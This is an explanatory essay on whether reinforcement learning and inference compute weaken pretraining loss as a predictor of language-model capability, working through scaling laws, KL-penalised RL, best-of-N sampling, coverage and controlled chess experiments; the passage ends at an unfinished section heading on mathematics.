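# Whether Reinforcement Learning and Inference Compute Break the Link Between Pretraining Loss and AI Capability

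## How forecasts get from pretraining compute to capability

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Base models get better at predicting text in a very consistent way as developers use more computation ("compute") in pretraining. Until 2024, better prediction also went with greater ability, closely enough that many forecasters used prediction as a stand-in for ability. They projected how much compute developers would have in some future year and used that to estimate what AI would be able to do.

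Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on two other ways to make models more capable. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The other is to have a finished model do much more computation before it answers. Neither changes the base model's prediction score, so forecasters disagree about how much that score still indicates about capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that these methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, liked the measure but objected that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture".

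### The loss of a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score a model's predictions by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred. The example below applies this to "Water boils at 100 degrees", using invented probabilities and counting each word as one token.

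| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | boils | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Water boils | at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Water boils at | 100 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Water boils at 100 | degrees | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The last column adds up to 3.61, and dividing by four gives a loss of 0.90 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Running the logarithm backwards gives e^(−0.90) ≈ 0.41. So a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.41, in the sense that a model giving exactly 0.41 every time would get the same loss. (This is the geometric mean. The ordinary average of the four probabilities is higher, 0.475, because the logarithm is hard on bad misses: one token at probability 0.01 would add 4.6 nats, more than this whole sentence.)

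This number is called pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Researchers compute the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because it could otherwise score well by memorising. They also need to use the same text for every model. OpenAI, for example, used a fixed sample of its own code for 13 base models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Even on the same text, models that split it into tokens differently get different per-token averages, which is one of Mowshowitz's reasons for doubting comparisons between companies.

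### The scaling law

Researchers count pretraining compute in arithmetic operations, at roughly six per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The scaling law relates this quantity, C, to the loss, L:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

The loss is a floor, E, plus a remainder that shrinks by the same fraction each time compute doubles. A sets the size of the remainder, and α sets how fast it shrinks. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret the floor as the unpredictability of the data itself. Even a perfect model could not be certain which word follows "She ordered a". The remainder, or reducible loss, estimates how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

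Under this law, loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But the trend was extremely steady across eight orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, correctly predicted its final loss.

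It is harder to say how much a given fall in loss matters, because nobody knows the floor well. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of it for natural language. If the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the floor is zero, a ninth of the reducible loss is gone. If the floor is 0.70, the same fall removes half. Their 2020 experiments give some reason to think that small falls near the floor matter. When they retrained image-generating models to classify pictures, classification kept improving smoothly with model size even where the original loss had nearly flattened out. So a flat-looking loss curve was weak evidence of stalled ability even before RL became a factor.

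### Crossing from loss to capability

Forecasters predict loss in order to predict capability, so they need a function that turns pretraining compute or loss into a measure of capability, such as a test score. They usually do this in two steps, using a scaling law to predict loss from compute and then an S-shaped (logistic) curve to predict accuracy from loss. The S shape makes sense because accuracy starts near the level of random guessing and flattens as it approaches its maximum. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states that the second step assumes average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and a logistic curve describes the relationship well. It criticises such curves as too rigid.

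In a hypothetical example of the second step, accuracy is 12% at a loss of 1.00, 50% at 0.90, 88% at 0.80 and 98% at 0.70. Reducing loss by 0.10 nats raises accuracy by 38 points in the middle of the curve but by only 10 near the top. Where the curve is steep, a small error in predicted loss makes the capability forecast much less accurate.

Some researchers try to reduce the problem by choosing a middle quantity closer to the task. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes earlier work that replaces general loss with the probability a model gives to the correct answers of the benchmark itself. Others skip the middle. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two fitted steps compound each other's errors, and they go from compute to accuracy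 directly:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and each benchmark has its own A and α. The Apple team fitted the law to smaller models and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of two percentage points. OpenAI had used a similar shortcut for GPT-4, predicting its success on most of a set of Python exercises from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

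These results are good, but they extrapolate only a short way. The basic Apple law also assumes a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and its coefficients are fitted to one training recipe at a time. Timeline models, which estimate when AI will reach some large milestone, need a relationship between pretraining compute and capability that holds across many changes of recipe and far beyond the data, for a target that no benchmark measures directly.

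One way to correct for changing recipes is to use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If a developer uses 10^25 operations, and current methods need a fifth of the compute that the reference year's methods did for the same result, effective compute is 5 × 10^25. The forecaster then uses that number in the bridge in place of C. A bridge that starts from measured loss doesn't need this correction for better pretraining methods, because the loss already reflects them.

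"The same result" can mean the same loss or the same benchmark score. An analyst who uses loss will count better pretraining methods but not gains from RL. If the analyst uses benchmark scores, RL counts too, and effective compute no longer describes pretraining alone. Two forecasts can therefore both use the term "effective compute" when only one of them includes gains from RL.

### Practice and thinking time

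In 2023 there was little reason to worry that later training would break the link between pretraining loss and capability. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further with RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The resulting model did no better on average than the base model on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. At least on tests of this kind, the further training had changed the model's style more than its ability.

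RL on checkable tasks trains a model's competence. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. These scores can carry little information. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess puzzles in which the model earns a reward of 1 if every move it plays matches the solution and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't identify which move was wrong, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

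AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives as its best guess that OpenAI began training its base models on automatically graded problems around 2023 or 2024. The public saw the result in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. o1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained with large-scale RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI showed that o1's scores on competition mathematics rose with more RL and also with more time to think. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek let outsiders study the method by releasing DeepSeek-R1 with downloadable weights and a paper on how it had used RL to turn an existing base model into a reasoning model.

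Both releases separated the quantity that forecasters tracked from the product that people used. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling work and later became Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. A base model has one loss on a given text, however many reasoning models its developer later makes from it.

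Reasoning models also made inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer, much more important. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes forty times that. A model can also use more inference compute by attempting a problem several times. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts (pass@1 is the ordinary success rate). A high pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

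### Three hypotheses about the bridge

Suppose three hypothetical models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have pretraining losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80. As base models, they score 100, 110 and 120 on a capability index with no upper limit. Their developers then give all three the same amount of RL and inference compute. The table shows possible results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Base score | Hypothesis 1: fixed bonus | Hypothesis 2: bonus depends on loss | Hypothesis 3: order lost |
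|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.00 | 100 | 115 | 105 | 130 |
| Birch | 0.90 | 110 | 125 | 125 | 118 |
| Cedar | 0.80 | 120 | 135 | 145 | 124 |

Under hypothesis 1, RL and inference compute add a fixed bonus, here 15 points, regardless of the base model. This shifts the bridge upward without changing its shape. A forecaster can work out how much extra pretraining would have produced the same 15 points (the compute-equivalent gain), add it in, and forecast as before. The bonus may still grow from year to year as developers spend more on RL, but it must be the same for all base models given the same treatment.

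Hypothesis 2 makes the bonus depend on the base model's loss. In the table, Ash gains 5 points and Cedar 25, so a 0.10-nat difference in loss corresponds to a 20-point gap after the bonus, up from 10 before it. Weaker models could instead gain more, which would narrow the gaps. Loss still predicts capability under this hypothesis, but the forecaster must also forecast how much RL and inference compute each model gets. Shen and colleagues report this pattern in small chess models, where pretraining loss predicted performance after RL well for a given amount of RL compute. In coding tests without any RL, Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts raised the pass rate faster in models with more pretraining compute.

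Hypotheses 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table, because which one fits can depend on the scale used to measure the gain from RL. Suppose RL doubles every model's odds of solving a problem. Success rates of 10%, 50% and 90% become 18%, 67% and 95%. All three models received the same bonus as a multiple of their odds, but they gained 8, 17 and 5 percentage points respectively.

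Under hypothesis 3, loss no longer orders the models by capability, and Ash ends up the most capable despite having the worst loss. This might happen if RL builds on something that average loss hardly reflects, such as how much worked mathematics the pretraining text contained. Finding that released models don't rank by loss would not be enough to establish hypothesis 3, because their RL budgets may differ and companies rarely publish them. Under hypothesis 2, if Ash's developer spent a hundred times more on RL and Ash rose from 105 to 130, it would overtake Birch at 125. The ranking by loss would then fail, but it would return once the RL budgets matched.

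One analysis of public models counts against the most sweeping form of hypothesis 3. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses base-model loss and release date to predict how 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. At constant loss, scores rose by about 7 points a year, so a forecast from loss alone would have underestimated them by more each year. The fit is less decisive than it looks because the models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and almost any measure of scale would probably rank them roughly correctly over so wide a range. Ivanov's formula also assumes, as hypothesis 1 does, that the yearly gain is the same at every level of loss, so it cannot show whether better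 base models gain more.

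## Why capability can rise while pretraining loss stays the same

In Ivanov's data, models with the same pretraining loss scored higher each year. This can happen because loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, while success at a task often depends on a few tokens.

Suppose a mathematical solution runs to 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are routine and 10 are decisive, meaning that a wrong choice at any of them ruins the answer. A model that gets each decisive token right with probability 0.9 solves the problem 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time, while a model with probability 0.6 solves it 0.6% of the time. Their losses on the decisive tokens differ by only 10 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.6) ≈ 4.1 nats, or 0.004 nats per token over the whole solution. If the weaker model makes up this difference by predicting wording and punctuation slightly better in the other 990 tokens, the two models have the same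 loss, even though the stronger one solves the problem nearly sixty times as often.

Real text is similarly lopsided. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that most tokens are nearly certain given the preceding text and only a few are "pivotal". *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models, and models trained longer after their loss had levelled off, did better on downstream tasks than other models with the same loss.

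### Reward and the base model's probabilities

RL can raise the probability of the right choices at decisive steps. How far it should raise them depends on the training objective. For a given question, let π_base(y) be the probability that the base model writes answer y, π(y) the same probability after training, and r(y) the reward. A common objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

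(average reward under π) − β·KL(π‖π_base)

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and positive otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, says that the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 uses this objective. Some researchers now argue for dropping the penalty.

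The best possible π has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the optimum, we can take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the π_base terms and leaves β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Training cannot change Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective peaks where the divergence is zero, at π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

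Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the base model is right 5% of the time, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^5 ≈ 148 and leaves the wrong ones alone. Correct answers then have a total weight of 0.05 × 148 ≈ 7.4, against 0.95 for wrong ones, so the success rate is 7.4/(7.4 + 0.95) ≈ 89%. Other starting points give very different results at the same β:

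| Base model's success rate | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

Each row's odds are multiplied by the same factor, as in hypothesis 1 on an odds scale, but the model in the first row remains useless.

Moving from 5% to 89% success requires a divergence of only 2.3 nats over a whole answer, according to Dymetman's formula, and perfect success would require only −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats. Over a 1,000-token answer, that averages two or three thousandths of a nat per token, about as small as the gap between the two models in the opening example.

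As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum becomes the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. The correct answers keep their relative proportions, and all of them are answers the base model could already write. Actual training can end up far from this optimum. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is rewarded when the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, but the toy model's last digit depends only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered distribution. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

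*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a basic RL method can make the best answers far less likely, even when the model can represent any distribution and the base model covered those answers well. The penalty pulls the model back strongly only after most of this drop has happened. The drop may explain why some RL-trained models fall behind their base models when both get many attempts.

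### How RL affects the prediction of ordinary text

RL doesn't change the recorded pretraining loss, because that loss was measured on the base model. A developer could instead measure the RL-trained model's loss on ordinary text, but that loss may well rise as the model becomes more capable. Ordinary text contains people's mistakes, and a model trained to avoid a mistake is worse at predicting text that contains it. In the 5% example, each wrong answer became 8.4 times less likely, which adds ln 8.4 ≈ 2.1 nats to the loss on that answer.

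*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in Llama 2 and OLMo models after RL from human feedback. The tuned models predicted text consistently worse than their base models across nine collections, including chat data, and further training on the target text did not close the gap. On their own text, the tuned models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. These were chat models from before o1, so the size of the effect may differ in reasoning models.

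### Many attempts at the same problem

Inference compute can raise success without changing any parameters at all. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.05 and k = 64, this comes to about 96%, higher than the 89% that RL reached from the same base model in the example above. But repeated sampling needs a checker to pick out a correct answer every time someone asks a question, whereas RL on checkable tasks needs the checker during training.

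An imperfect checker can make extra attempts harmful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer. With 64 attempts, such an answer turns up about 6% of the time, and picking the top score gives a correct answer about 90% of the time. With 5,000 attempts, it almost always turns up, and accuracy falls below 1%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the highest-scoring of N answers, known as best-of-N, can deteriorate like this once N passes a critical point. The paper also reports this decline on school mathematics problems with a learned scoring model. Its alternative method avoids the decline by limiting the influence of unusually high scores.

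No selection method can fully make up for a poor base model when the scores contain errors. Huang and colleagues show that the unavoidable worst-case shortfall in reward grows with √(C·ε²), where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error and C measures how rarely the base model writes the desired answers. If the goal is to match the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, C equals 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly.

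The formula for pass@k applies to one problem at a time, so a model's average pass@1 on a benchmark doesn't determine its average pass@k. One model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem, and another a 10% chance on half the problems and none on the rest. Both average 5% at pass@1, but with 64 attempts per problem the first reaches 96%, while the second cannot exceed 50%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that if RL leaves a model with no chance on some share of problems, a base model with a small chance on every problem eventually overtakes it as attempts increase. But when the base model's chance on many problems is much smaller than 1/k, where k is the number of attempts, the RL-trained model can score higher.

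### Coverage: what pretraining has to supply

Both repeated sampling and RL depend on coverage, the probability that the base model places on good answers. Loss only partly captures coverage. Suppose each question on a test has exactly one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%, on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of questions and e^(−20), about two in a billion, on the rest.

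| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| Pass@1 | 13.5% | 90% |
| Pass@100 | over 99.99% | 90% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish such cases with a "coverage profile", the share of good answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, where N is the number of attempts. In the test above, this is the share of questions that the model has at most a 1/N chance of answering correctly. Lower is better, and at N = 100 it is zero for A and 10% for B. Apart from a constant, loss is the average logarithm of the factor by which the model's probabilities are too low, whereas the coverage profile counts only the answers for which that factor is at least N. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a reliable checker works if and only if the coverage profile is good.

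A low loss guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee is very weak for long answers. The loss-based bound guarantees that a model misses at most a share ε of good answers only after roughly exp(KL/ε) attempts, where KL is the model's excess loss over a whole answer. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so with ε = 0.1 the bound is e^100 attempts, more than anyone could make.

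In practice, models do much better than this. Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find paths through graphs. The excess loss per answer grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not get worse. During training, loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one for repeated sampling. Loss predicted pass@N about as well as coverage did when N was small, but coverage was the better predictor when N was large.

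Next-token training still tends to improve coverage because the logarithm heavily penalizes extreme misses. If a model gives 10% of the training examples a probability 1,000 times too low, its average loss rises by 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.7 nats per example, and training strongly counteracts such an increase. A few rare cases can also make loss very high while hardly affecting coverage. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 cases. A model that has seen 500 examples without the event may give it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, yet it fails to cover only 0.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues prove a general version, in which coverage improves with more training data at a rate that need not depend on the length of the answers.

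The proof assumes that the training text contains good answers often enough. Its main form also assumes that the model could in principle match the text's distribution exactly. The proof applies more directly to the idealised best fit to the data than to one-pass learning, and the paper shows that ordinary gradient descent can cover long answers poorly.

Heavy training on a small dataset can break the connection. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 mathematics problems to answer without showing reasoning. With more passes over the data, pass@1 on new problems rose, but pass@N fell steadily for N of 256 and above. The model was growing overconfident, much like Model B. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) proposes training for the number of attempts a model will get, which for N = 1 is ordinary cross-entropy training. With N = 64, an answer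 that already has a probability of 0.5 gets almost no training signal, while one at 0.0001 gets nearly the full signal.

### Longer reasoning as longer computation

A chain of thought lets a model perform more steps that depend on one another than short repeated attempts do. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of dependent steps. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can build on the earlier result.

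*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that writing intermediate tokens expands the set of problems a transformer can solve. The paper compares transformers with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer with fixed depth and numerical precision that must answer immediately can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can simulate any circuit with T gates, provided its internal width grows slowly with the length of the input. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. The attention mechanism retrieves the gate's two inputs, and the rest of the network combines them into an output that later gates can use.

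One example is tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer of the kind studied can do this for inputs of every length if it must answer immediately, but it can if it writes one step per rearrangement. In experiments, small transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five options, while those with written steps did well. Models trained to predict the intermediate results, but unable to write them down and read them back, did worse than those with written steps, so the extra training does not fully explain the improvement. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) likewise argues that tasks requiring a lot of serial computation should need a chain of thought.

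Pretraining loss largely doesn't measure this ability. In a loss test, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, so it never writes and uses its own notes.

The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to tell whether a string of 50 bits had an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the examples showed the bit-by-bit working, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the models still scored around 50%, no better than guessing, when they always chose the most likely next token. They had learned to work through the string bit by bit, but their most likely response was a short guess. RL then raised accuracy to 100% using a tiny fraction of that number of examples.

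The arithmetic is simple. The long method is always right, and a short guess is right half the time. If training keeps only correct attempts, the odds of a long response double each round, taking its share from 25% to 40% and then 57%. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this route works efficiently as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the pretraining data. (A transformer could represent the one-step answer to this particular task. The obstacle was the number of examples it would need to learn it.)

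### When there is nothing to reward

The formula for π* assumes that training can find every correct answer, however rare, but an actual run learns only from the attempts it samples. RL algorithms often sample a group of k attempts at the same question, and the chance that a group contains a success is pass@k. With 1,000 groups of 16 attempts, a base model with a 0.1% success rate should produce about 16 groups that contain a success to reinforce. If the success rate is one in a million, the expected number is 0.016, and the run will almost certainly learn nothing.

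*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that this expected number determined the outcome in a simple game world. When the number was above a threshold, RL discovered a new action and applied it across different rules, but when it was below, RL only strengthened what the model already tended to do. Near the threshold, the result depended on luck. The threshold formula did not extend to new model sizes, so it cannot yet be used to tell whether large models are above or below the threshold.

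*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that, for a simplified language model, the number of reward checks RL needs grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the base model's chance of answering correctly. If the base model is no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding individual steps can avoid this exponential growth. For example, if an answer has 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it produces a fully correct answer about once in a million tries. With a checker that confirms each step before the model moves on, it needs only about 40 attempts at individual steps.

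Experiments with language models show the same dependence on early successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. All four failed, even though two of them ran about five times longer than the others. All four worked when the base model started with a success rate of about 20%. Shen and colleagues consider it impractical to start RL from a randomly initialised language model because it would almost never earn a reward.

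So theory does not imply that pretraining loss caps success, but it does suggest that the gain from RL depends on the base model, as in hypothesis 2. With a limited number of attempts, a model that sometimes succeeds can improve greatly while a slightly weaker one gains nothing. Training the weaker model on a very small amount of text may be enough for RL to start working. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), RL on a single competition mathematics problem stalled near 10% success. When the researchers first trained the model on a correct derivation, RL raised its success rate to about 85%.

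## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

If the gain from RL depends on the base model, forecasters need to know how strong that dependence is and whether pretraining loss captures it. Comparing released models can't answer these questions, because their training recipes and RL budgets differ. Since 2025, several academic groups have trained small models from scratch with known differences in pretraining, then applied the same RL to each.

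### A controlled experiment in chess

Shen and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in chess, where a program can check every move exactly. They wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination and a flag for events such as check), using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The pretraining loss therefore measures how well a model predicts human moves, including mistakes, rather than how well it plays.

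The second stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples using the same next-token method. Each example was a chess puzzle with written reasoning that set out several possible lines of play and then the best one. RL then used a larger set of puzzles and rewarded only fully correct solutions. To rule out memorised answers, the team removed every game in the pretraining data that passed through a position used in the puzzles.

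The main results come from 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They cover four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each pretrained on several different amounts of text. Over the range tested, a model's success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time RL compute grew tenfold. Two numbers therefore describe each run: the success rate at some fixed amount of RL compute, and the slope. Shen and colleagues found that they could predict both from the pretraining stage, and combined them into one law:

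R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10^20 operations. When C_RL equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L_pt) is the success rate that a model with pretraining loss L_pt reaches after 10^20 operations of RL. The slope g(N, T) is the number of points that a model with N parameters, pretrained on T tokens, gains per tenfold increase in RL compute.

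The fitted curve is f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85·e^(−12.85·L). It gives a success rate of about 14% at a loss of 0.55 and 24% at a loss of 0.50. The example below combines these values with invented slopes of 3 points for the weaker model and 5 for the stronger one.

| RL compute (operations) | Weaker model (loss 0.55) | Stronger model (loss 0.50) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
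| 10^19 | 11% | 19% | 8 points |
| 10^20 | 14% | 24% | 10 points |

The stronger model starts ahead, and its lead grows with RL compute. The weaker model gains 3 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, so it would need about 2,000 times as much (10^(10/3)) to reach 24%. That assumes the straight line continues, which it can't do indefinitely. The full curve is probably S-shaped, and most of the runs ended before it flattened. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough to estimate a ceiling. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation, so more RL would probably not have let the worst of these models catch up with the best.

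### How well loss predicted the result

Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate after RL. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if a lower loss always meant a higher success rate, was 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10^20. Under hypothesis 3, in which RL makes loss a worse predictor of capability, the correlation should have fallen as RL compute increased.

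It may have risen because pass@1 after RL reflects what pass@16 measured before RL. RL often makes a model solve on the first try problems it previously solved only occasionally, and before RL, loss explained 89% of the variation in pass@16 but only 77% of the variation in pass@1.

The slope was harder to predict. It rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and more weakly with model size. If two models have the same loss, the law predicts a slightly steeper slope for a smaller model trained on more text than for a larger one trained on less. Ten times as much text added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4, depending on which model size Shen and colleagues left out of the fit. The pattern did not hold on the easiest puzzles, because the strongest models had little room to improve.

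The team also tested the law by predicting each run's result from the other 35. The typical error was 1 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss and 2 points when they predicted the loss too. When they left out the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their results from models of 200 million parameters or fewer, the error rose to 4.8 points. That test extrapolates by a factor of only 3.4 in model size, much less than timeline forecasts do.

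### Whether better chess models gained more

The law describes success after RL, whereas hypotheses 1 and 2 are about the gain. Shen and colleagues also fitted a curve for success just before RL, 14.62·10^(−4.30·L). Subtracting one curve from the other gives the gain at any loss:

| Pretraining loss | Before RL | After 10^20 operations of RL | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 5 points | 2.5 |
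| 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 8 points | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 14 points | 2.8 |

Better base models gained many more percentage points from RL, as hypothesis 2 predicts. However, RL multiplied the odds of success by almost the same factor for all three, which is closer to hypothesis 1. The odds multiplier reaches 3.7 at a loss of 0.45, but this is close to the estimated floor of 0.41, where the curves may be less reliable. The curve for success before RL also explains only 70% of the variation. The chess results are strong evidence that loss predicts the outcome of RL, but weaker evidence that better base models gain more from it.

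### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how to divide it between pretraining and RL. RL uses more compute per token. Shen and colleagues count about ten operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in pretraining, because the model must generate the attempt, a reference copy of the model must score it, and training must then process it.

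For small budgets, nearly all the compute belonged in pretraining, since extra RL could not make up for too little of it. As budgets grew, the best share for RL rose, going from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Across model sizes, the fitted law puts the best RL share at about 20% for the budget at which a 50-million-parameter model is best, and 28% for the budget at which a 680-million-parameter model is best. A somewhat different split performs almost as well, but the upward trend was robust. If the trend holds for larger models, predictions of capability based on pretraining compute alone will leave out a growing share of the compute developers use to improve their models.

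The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. RL consistently raised pass@1, but it left pass@16 nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more effectively than RL did.

### Easy and hard puzzles

The team tracked how RL changed the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After RL, the right move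 eventually ranked first, though another wrong move kept substantial probability.

These results complicate the view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They also help explain why average performance can be predictable when performance on individual problems is not. The same RL run makes the model more likely to solve some hard problems and reinforces its errors on others, and the overall success rate shows only the net effect.

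### The same pattern in mathematics

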